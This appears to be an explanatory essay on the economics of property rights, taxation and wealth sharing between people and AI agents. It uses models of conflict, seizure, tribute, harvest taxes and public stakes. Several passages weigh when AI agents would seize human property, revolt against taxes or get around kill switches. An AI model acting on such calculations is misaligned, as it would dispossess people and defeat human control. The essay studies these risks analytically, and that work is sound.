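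Another forum exchange concerned the enclosures in England, which deprived many peasants of land they had lived off. One side stressed that most of these peasants stayed poor for the rest of their lives, while the other stressed that living standards eventually rose for all classes. Both could be right, because a legal system can dispossess a large group while other owners remain secure and the economy grows.

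### When property rights arise

Demsetz (1967), in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights*, argued that property rights develop when they become worth setting up and enforcing. If anyone may hunt anywhere, a hunter who spares a beaver gains little, because someone else will probably catch it. Landowners have a reason to spare animals, but they have to guard their land.

Accounts from the 1630s and 1640s mention no private hunting land among the Indigenous people around Quebec. The fur trade then made beavers more valuable, so overhunting did more economic harm. By the 1720s, hunters were marking their grounds by carving crests into trees, and by the middle of the century, these territories were fairly stable. On the southwestern plains, the animals had less commercial value and wandered long distances, so private hunting grounds weren't worth guarding.

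By the same reasoning, AI agents would probably want property rights among themselves, because they would compete for valuable chips, energy and land and could easily monitor boundaries. But Demsetz's theory explains when a group creates property rights, not who belongs to the group. The fur trade led hunters to recognise each other's claims to beavers, and AI agents could similarly recognise each other's claims without recognising those of humans.

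A custom from Quebec is more encouraging. A starving hunter could kill and eat someone else's beaver as long as he left the fur and the tail. Owners lose little by allowing such an exception when they place little value on what others need to survive.

### When the strong take what they want

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models an economy in which strength replaces ownership. Everyone knows who is stronger than whom, and a stronger agent can take anything from a weaker one without using up any resources. The strongest agent takes the goods it likes best, the next strongest chooses from what is left, and so on. Under standard assumptions, the outcome is Pareto efficient, as in a competitive market.

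Piccione and Rubinstein assume that nobody can consume more than a limited amount, because otherwise the strongest agent would take everything. Suppose AI agents are stronger than people and there are 100 units of land. If the agents can use at most 40 units, people get 60. If the agents can use 90, people get 10, the same amount they got in the market example when they owned only machines and rents rose to $6,000. AI agents with modest aims would therefore leave people something even without law.

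Production can make the jungle inefficient. Suppose an AI agent could put its solar panels on farmland or in a desert and doesn't care which. If it chooses farmland, people go hungry although the agent gains nothing. In a market, the agent would have a reason to choose the desert because land there is cheaper.

Using force usually takes resources, however. In *Anarchy*, Skaperdas (2005) describes models, pioneered by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, in which each side divides its resources between weapons and useful goods. In the simplest version, a side's share of all the goods equals its share of all the weapons.

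Suppose people and AI agents each have 100 units of resources. People can turn each unit into 1 unit of goods, and AI agents can turn it into 4. The table shows what each side gets if it chooses the amount of weapons that is best for itself.

| | AI agents get | People get | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property is secure, so nobody makes weapons | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Property is insecure and both sides' weapons are equally good | 83 | 167 | 250 |
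| Property is insecure and AI weapons are 16 times as effective | 244 | 78 | 322 |

In the second row, people do better than they would with secure property. They give up few goods by making weapons, so they put 83 units of resources into weapons, while AI agents put in only 42. Skaperdas points to peoples of Central Asia who conquered more productive states, but he warns that the less productive side doesn't always win in more general versions of the model. People probably wouldn't win against AI agents that were also better at making weapons. In the third row, people put everything they have into weapons and still get less than they could produce in peace.

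The two sides don't have to fight to reach these outcomes. War destroys goods and is risky, so both usually prefer to divide the goods according to their chances of winning. An earlier paper by Skaperdas, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* (1992), also found that conflict isn't inevitable when there are no property rights, and that one side can dominate the other even when they cooperate. If people's property became insecure, they might therefore lose it through regular payments to AI agents rather than through war.

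Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, found that such a balance lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and incomes stay above what each side needs to survive. Suppose one side has twice as many weapons as the other. If that makes it twice as likely to win, the weaker side can still demand a third of the goods, but if it becomes 16 times as likely to win, the weaker side can demand only 6 percent.

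### When respecting property pays

A simple test compares a single seizure with many years of peaceful dealings. Suppose everything people own is worth 100 to AI agents and seizing it would cost them 20, for example because of damage and resistance. Seizure then gains them 80. If their discount rate is 5 percent and peaceful dealings with people are worth v a year to them, respecting property pays when:

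v ÷ 0.05 ≥ 80, or v ≥ 4

The number v includes everything the agents would lose each year by seizing people's property, such as people's work and the trust of other owners. The table shows how the required value changes.

| Discount rate | Human assets | Cost of seizing them | Dealings must be worth at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 20 | 4 a year |
| 1% | 100 | 20 | 0.8 a year |
| 10% | 100 | 20 | 8 a year |
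| 5% | 100 | 60 | 2 a year |
| 5% | 398 | 20 | 18.9 a year |

Patient AI agents are less of a threat to human property in this test, but their patience also helps them accumulate a larger share of wealth. The last row uses what people own after 23 years in the common worked example if AI workers keep their pay. As people become richer, seizing their property becomes more tempting unless seizure also becomes more expensive or dealing with them becomes more valuable.

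The test can also quantify the precedent argument. Suppose AI agents own 900 units, and seizing human property would make them spend an extra 0.5 percent of their wealth each year guarding it from one another. That would cost them 4.5 units a year, so they would do better to leave people alone even if people contributed nothing else. If the agents owned 9,900 units, extra guarding costs of about 0.04 percent a year would be enough to deter a seizure. The precedent argument therefore becomes stronger as people's share of wealth shrinks, provided AI owners would feel less safe after a seizure.

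A single agent might still want to seize human property. If it owned 9 of the 900 units, it could gain 80, while its own guarding costs would rise by only 0.045 a year, which has a present value of 0.9. AI owners would therefore need to stop one another, for example by paying for a common police force.

Patience can also make war more attractive. In an example by Skaperdas, two states produce 100 units of goods in each of two periods and spend 20 each on weapons. If they share the goods equally, each keeps 30 per period. A war would destroy 20 units in the first period, so each side could expect 20 in that period. The winner would have all 100 units in the second period and need no weapons, so each side could expect 50 on average in that period, compared with 30 under peace. Both sides prefer war if they value the second period more than half as much as the first.

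Patience has opposite effects in the two cases because the costs and benefits come at different times. In the test above, AI agents gain from seizure immediately and lose a little every year afterwards. In the Skaperdas example, a state loses at first and may gain later. AI agents could be in the state's position if they expected people to remain a threat. If dealing with people were worth 6 a year but guarding against sabotage cost 3, the net value would be 3, below the required 4.

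### Why dealing with people could become less valuable

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models people and AI systems bargaining over a fixed amount of resources. In the model, AI systems that don't care about people leave them as well off as they were before AI only if the systems depend on something people supply or people can inflict large losses on the systems.

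Suppose AI has made resources five times as productive in human hands, so people need only a fifth of them to live as well as before. If a fifth is also enough for people to keep contributing to production, AI systems can gain from a deal that leaves people that share, as long as losing the human contribution would reduce AI systems' output by more than a fifth. Once AI systems can do everything themselves, they would agree to the deal only if people could otherwise destroy more than a fifth of that output.

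Both kinds of leverage may shrink. Robots that can build power stations and chip factories would end AI systems' dependence on people, and the same amount of sabotage matters less to a larger AI economy. Mohseni assumes these trends rather than deriving them from the model, and new tasks for people could slow the decline in dependence. People could also come to need much less leverage. If AI made resources 100 times as productive in human hands, people would need only 1 percent of them to be as well off as before.

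If people lost leverage, AI agents might not seize their property at once. Suppose dealing with people is worth 8 to an AI agent this year and 3 percent less each year after that. Suppose also that the agent could gain 80 by seizing their property at any time, and that having the 80 a year earlier is worth 4. The agent would wait until the yearly benefit of dealing with people fell below 4, which would take about 23 years. But people who expected this might act before then. Mohseni cites research on why wars start, which finds that a rising power can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger, so a declining power may prefer to act early.

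*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) is more optimistic. It argues that even a superintelligent AI with no concern for people would take everything only if it was short-sighted and people could neither punish it nor move to a rival AI. If people could move, rival AIs would compete for them by taking less. A patient AI without rivals would act like a rational autocrat and leave people enough to keep them producing.

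That could still be a poor deal for people. Suppose they would produce 100 units if the AI took nothing, and 1 unit less for each percentage point of their output that it took. The AI would get the most by taking half, in which case people would produce 50 units and keep 25.

Thompson also suggests that people could threaten to produce only what they need to survive. An AI can't steal goods that don't exist yet, so it might pay for them in advance. But the threat works only if people make something the AI wants. People who live off land and machines that AI agents already run have no future work to withhold, so they would have to rely on punishment or on the precedent argument.

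### What gradual losses would do

The common worked example assumed secure property. When AI workers keep their pay, human wealth grows by 6 percent a year and all wealth by 16 percent, so the human share is e^(−0.10t) after t years. Now suppose people also lose 2 percent of their wealth to AI systems each year, through diversion, unfair taxes or tribute:

growth of human wealth = 0.10 − 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.04

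human wealth share = e^(−0.12t)

Total wealth still grows by 16 percent because the wealth one side loses goes to the other, and both spend the same fraction of what they own.

| Human wealth lost to AI systems each year | Growth of human wealth | Human wealth after 23 years | Human wealth share after 23 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% a year | 398 | 10% |
| 2% | 4% a year | 251 | 6% |
| 6% | zero | 100 | 2.5% |
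| 10% | −4% a year | 40 | 1% |

People still become richer if they lose 2 percent of their wealth a year. If they lose more than 6 percent, their wealth shrinks even though the economy grows fast. If people owned the AI workers and collected their pay, their wealth would shrink only if losses exceeded 16 percent a year. With a loss of 2 percent a year, they would have 2,503 units after 23 years, or 63 percent of the total.

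The same average loss could come from a small risk of losing everything. If people faced a 2 percent risk each year that AI systems would seize all their property, they would have about a 63 percent chance of still owning it after 23 years. Assuming they kept saving as before, they would then own 398 units if no seizure had happened and nothing if one had. The average is again 251, but the danger would not show up in figures for human wealth until the seizure happened.

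Fear of seizure could also lower people's wealth even if no seizure ever came, because people have less reason to save money they may lose. With the textbook preferences, a 2 percent yearly risk of losing everything affects saving in the same way as raising the discount rate by 2 percentage points. People would spend 6 percent of their wealth each year instead of 4, and after 23 years without a seizure, they would own 251 units instead of 398.

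## Taxes, guaranteed incomes and reserved property

In the last example, wealth passed from people to AI systems each year, and taxes could move it the other way. The second welfare theorem shows what such transfers might achieve, but not what a government should tax or how much. Korinek and Lockwood answer both questions for two stages, first while people still do most of the consuming and then once AI systems absorb much of the output.

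### Taxing what people consume

Rich countries now raise most of their revenue from labour income. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a wage tax can raise, as a share of output:

maximum revenue = labour share ÷ (1 + ε × labour share)

Here ε measures how much less people work when their take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, a wage tax can raise up to 46 percent of output when the labour share is 60 percent, but less than 5 percent when it is 5 percent. The United States collects about 25 percent of output in taxes.

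Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax consumption instead, because a constant consumption tax doesn't discourage saving. Suppose someone can spend $1,000 now or save it at 5 percent interest. With a 25 percent consumption tax, the money buys $800 of goods now or $840 next year, so saving still earns 5 percent. A 50 percent tax on interest would cut that return to 2.5 percent. Raising all US revenue this way would require a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent.

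In an economy where nobody earns wages, a consumption tax could in theory make people's consumption almost equal. Suppose one person owns 90 units, another owns 10, and the government divides the revenue equally between them. With a tax of 100 percent, they can consume 70 and 30 units, and with a tax of 900 percent, 54 and 46. In practice, evasion and people's ability to produce things untaxed at home would limit the rate. A tax on the return to capital could then help, even though it discourages saving.

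A tax on land rent does not have this drawback, because nobody can produce less land in response. In the earlier land example, a 20 percent tax on rent left people without enough land. But if the government gave all the revenue to people, they would pay $72,000 in tax on their 60 units and receive $120,000, because AI agents would pay the tax on the other 40 units.

### Harvesting AI capital

A consumption tax raises little once AI systems absorb most of what the economy produces. Taxing the little that people still consume would mostly move goods from one person to another. Taxing what AI systems spend on their own goals would help, but Korinek and Lockwood assume governments can't do this. Even if they could, an AI system that reinvested everything would owe nothing.

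Some researchers conclude that governments would have to tax AI capital directly. They compare the capital to a growing tree that society can harvest. If society takes too much now, there will be less to take later.

In their model, a single AI entity owns all capital. Suppose that each year, after the entity has spent what it wants on its own goals, 100 units of capital have become 120. The government takes a fraction τ of the 120 for people to consume, and the rest is the next year's capital. Human consumption t years from now is then:

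consumption = τ × 120 × ((1 − τ) × 1.2)^t

A higher τ gives people a larger slice every year but slows growth. With the textbook preferences, people care about the logarithm of consumption, and they value each year β times as much as the one before. Adding up all future years and leaving out everything that doesn't depend on τ gives:

ln(τ) ÷ (1 − β) + β × ln(1 − τ) ÷ (1 − β)²

The first term is the gain from the larger slice, and the second is the loss from slower growth. The best rate is the one at which a small increase in τ adds as much to the first term as it takes from the second:

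1 ÷ τ = β ÷ ((1 − β) × (1 − τ)), so τ = 1 − β

If people value consumption 4 percent less for each year they wait, β is 0.96 and the best tax rate is 4 percent. The table shows what people would consume at tax rates of 2, 4 and 8 percent.

| Tax rate | Consumption now | After 23 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.4 | 100 | 8,000 |
| 4% | 4.8 | 124 | 5,700 |
| 8% | 9.6 | 93 | 1,400 |

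The 4 percent is a share of the whole capital stock, not of the income from it. In this example, it takes 4.8 of the 20 units the capital adds in the first year, the same as a 24 percent income tax.

The productivity of capital and the AI entity's goals do not affect the best rate, but this result holds only under the textbook preferences. If extra consumption loses its value faster, people who expect to be much richer later have more reason to consume now. Korinek and Lockwood put the best rate at about 11 percent when η, which measures how quickly that value falls, is 2 instead of 1. Their formula gives 7.5 percent when η is 1.35, the average answer in the survey of economists.

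The result also requires that the AI entity's welfare doesn't count, that its spending doesn't benefit people, and that it neither hides its capital nor moves it out of reach. The entity has textbook preferences, so it spends the same fraction of its wealth whatever the tax rate. An agent with linear preferences might respond to a high tax by spending everything at once, which would leave nothing to tax.

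The entity doesn't have to own the capital legally. Korinek and Lockwood say the model could also describe a few human owners who already have almost all they want and reinvest the rest. A non-profit that ran AI systems for humanity's benefit would follow the same rule, paying out 4 percent of its resources each year. If Kulveit's science foundation followed such a rule, living people would get some of the income it would otherwise reinvest.

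Governments already tax companies, which are non-human legal entities, so corporate tax could be a starting point. But companies can deduct depreciation and interest, and these deductions exempt roughly the ordinary return on capital, which is the return a harvest tax would have to fall on.

### What yearly transfers do to people's share

In the common worked example, people's share of wealth shrinks by 10 percent a year if AI workers keep their pay. Now suppose a fraction T of AI wealth passes to people each year, and people save and spend it like the rest of their wealth. Their share stops changing when the gain equals the loss:

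T × AI wealth share = 0.10 × human wealth share

The two shares add up to 1, so the human share settles at:

human wealth share = T ÷ (0.10 + T)

| AI wealth transferred each year | Human wealth after 23 years | Human share after 23 years | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 398 | 10% | 0% |
| 1% | 649 | 16% | 9% |
| 4% | 1,251 | 31% | 29% |
| 10% | 2,010 | 50% | 50% |

Total wealth still grows by 16 percent a year. With any transfer above zero, human wealth eventually grows just as fast, however little people own at the start. Even if AI systems began with all the wealth, a 4 percent transfer would bring people's share halfway to 29 percent in about five years.

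People in Korinek and Lockwood's model don't save any of the harvest. If AI systems in the common example owned everything and people consumed the whole 4 percent transfer each year, people would account for half of all consumption but own nothing, and the economy would grow by 12 percent a year instead of 16. If people instead saved the transfers and spent 4 percent of their wealth, as in the table, they would consume less for about 32 years and more after that. They would also have savings to live on if the transfers stopped.

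### Korinek's three options

In 2018, Korinek listed three policies for an economy where people and machines compete for land or energy: a regular subsistence income for people, a "human reservation" that gives people restricted property rights, and measures to steer technological progress.

In the land example, at a rent of $6,000 a year, each of the 50 people would need a subsistence income of $6,000 a year to rent the one unit of land that feeds them. If the rent rose to $60,000, the same $300,000 in total payments would feed only five people, so the income would have to rise with the price of food.

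Reserving 50 units of land for people would work at any rent. Without the restriction, people might sell or lease their land to AI agents. The drawback is that AI agents could not use those 50 units, however much they would pay.

Technology could reduce the cost of either policy, for example by raising crop yields so that people need less land. Korinek and Lockwood think that steering technology to make workers more useful stops helping once labour has lost most of its value, but making human necessities cheaper would still help.

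Governments would also have to decide whether people must work to receive a guaranteed income. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs find that a planner maximising total welfare would phase out work as machine income rises, starting with the least productive workers. According to Korinek and Lockwood, the same research supports a work requirement only if work has benefits that people overlook or that go to others, such as social contact or political stability.

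### Who controls the capital

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, set aside how the state raises money and compare ways of sharing it out. They rank the proposals by how much control people get over the capital that produces the income:

- With philanthropy, people depend on the owners' generosity and control nothing.
- With a universal basic income, the government pays everyone cash. People influence the owners only through their votes, which decide who writes the laws and taxes.
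- With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares and pays out the dividends. It can vote as a shareholder and collects its dividends even if a company moves abroad.
- With universal basic capital, people own the shares themselves, perhaps with limits on selling them.
- With universal basic capital and kill switches, each person could also shut down or even destroy some particular equipment.

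People who received cash could buy shares themselves, so a government needs a reason to give them capital instead. Trammell and Ho offer several. People might save too little because they are used to living on wages. Widely spread ownership might protect everyone from a few very powerful owners. A large fund can also invest in private companies that small savers can't buy into.

They also mention a ban on borrowing against future payments, which would protect impatient people from the outcome in Bewley's model.

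All of these schemes do better if AI systems own nothing, but some would still work if they could own property:

| Policy | If AI systems can own and save |
|---|---|
| Consumption tax | Raises less and less as the human consumption share falls |
| Basic or subsistence income | Works if the government can tax AI wealth or land |
| Sovereign wealth fund or basic capital | Pays dividends, but its share of wealth shrinks without new transfers |
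| Reserved land | Works if AI agents can't buy or lease that land |
| Cheaper necessities | Works whoever owns the capital |
| Kill switches | Work only if AI systems can't disable them |

A fund's share of wealth shrinks because it collects only the return on capital, while AI workers also save their pay. Suppose a public fund in the common example starts with 5 percent of all capital and reinvests everything. If people own the AI workers, the fund earns 20 percent a year and holds about 12 percent of all wealth after 23 years. If AI workers keep their pay, the fund earns 10 percent a year and grows tenfold over the same period, but its share falls to just over 1 percent.

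### Shares on offer in 2026

In 2026, several companies and politicians proposed giving the public a stake in AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's policy framework for the US government listed basic income, sovereign wealth models and equity sharing as possible responses to "unprecedented" unemployment.

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) proposes putting 5 percent of the company's own shares into a new fund if stockholders approve. The board could add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund might give money to charities or directly to particular groups of people. Anthropic would own the fund outright. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted three days later that the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive the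 money.

Cellini (2026), in *A Share of the Rent*, cites an estimate that the 5 percent would be worth about $100 billion if the company listed at $2 trillion. Paying out 4 percent of the $100 billion each year to all 340 million Americans would give each about $12.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders goes much further and would give the public 50 percent ownership of the largest AI companies, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders explains that companies would transfer the shares through a one-time 50 percent tax paid in stock. In Korinek and Lockwood's models, an unexpected one-time tax on existing capital is better than a continuing tax on its return, because it comes too late to discourage the investment. But they consider such a tax impractical, since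 people may see it as expropriation and investors may expect it to happen again.

Other ideas were vaguer. In June, President Trump planned to talk with AI companies about public equity in them, but Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found no legal mechanism for it. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, covered reported talks about a government stake in OpenAI. In October, Elon Musk promised every child in America one share in SpaceX, which Cellini valued at $146.

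These proposals all divide ownership among people and assume that AI systems own nothing, which was true in 2026. If AI systems began to own property, even the 50 percent stake in Sanders's bill would shrink as a share of all wealth unless the public kept receiving more.

### Whether anyone could collect

Trammell and Ho describe a common objection to guaranteed incomes, that the state may stop paying them once it no longer needs people's work. Democracy and the welfare state spread after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps partly because employers needed educated workers, who lived close together in cities and could strike. If robots did all the work, people would lose that power. Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* reported Korinek's view that the political will to share the gains from technology already seemed lacking.

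Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic, because nearly every developed country pays large sums to people whose work has little market value, including the elderly and the disabled. A rich person who stops paying taxes also faces a legal system that other taxpayers fund, and AI owners might police one another in the same way. But this would restrain only an owner who stopped paying alone, not a group who all decided to stop. Most voters today also expect to be old one day, which gives them a personal reason to support payments to the elderly.

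A harvest tax would give AI owners a strong reason to revolt. An AI agent with the textbook preferences and a discount rate of 4 percent would give up as much as 63 percent of its wealth to escape a 4 percent yearly tax forever. With a discount rate of 1 percent, it would give up as much as 98 percent. A revolt that destroyed half of what the agent owned could therefore be worth it, if the agent was sure of winning.

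Kill switches are one way to give people bargaining power even if their work was worthless. People could stop machines much as strikers withhold their labour. Trammell and Ho use the idea mainly to illustrate direct control, and warn of immense risks if governments handled it badly. An AI system capable of running a power grid might also find a way around the switch.

Another response is to set up the transfers early. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that public shareholdings acquired now could become the basis for sharing the gains later. In the common example, a 4 percent transfer that began only after 23 years would still raise people's share of wealth from 10 to 29 percent. But AI systems would own the other 90 percent when the transfer began, and people would have to get them to start paying.
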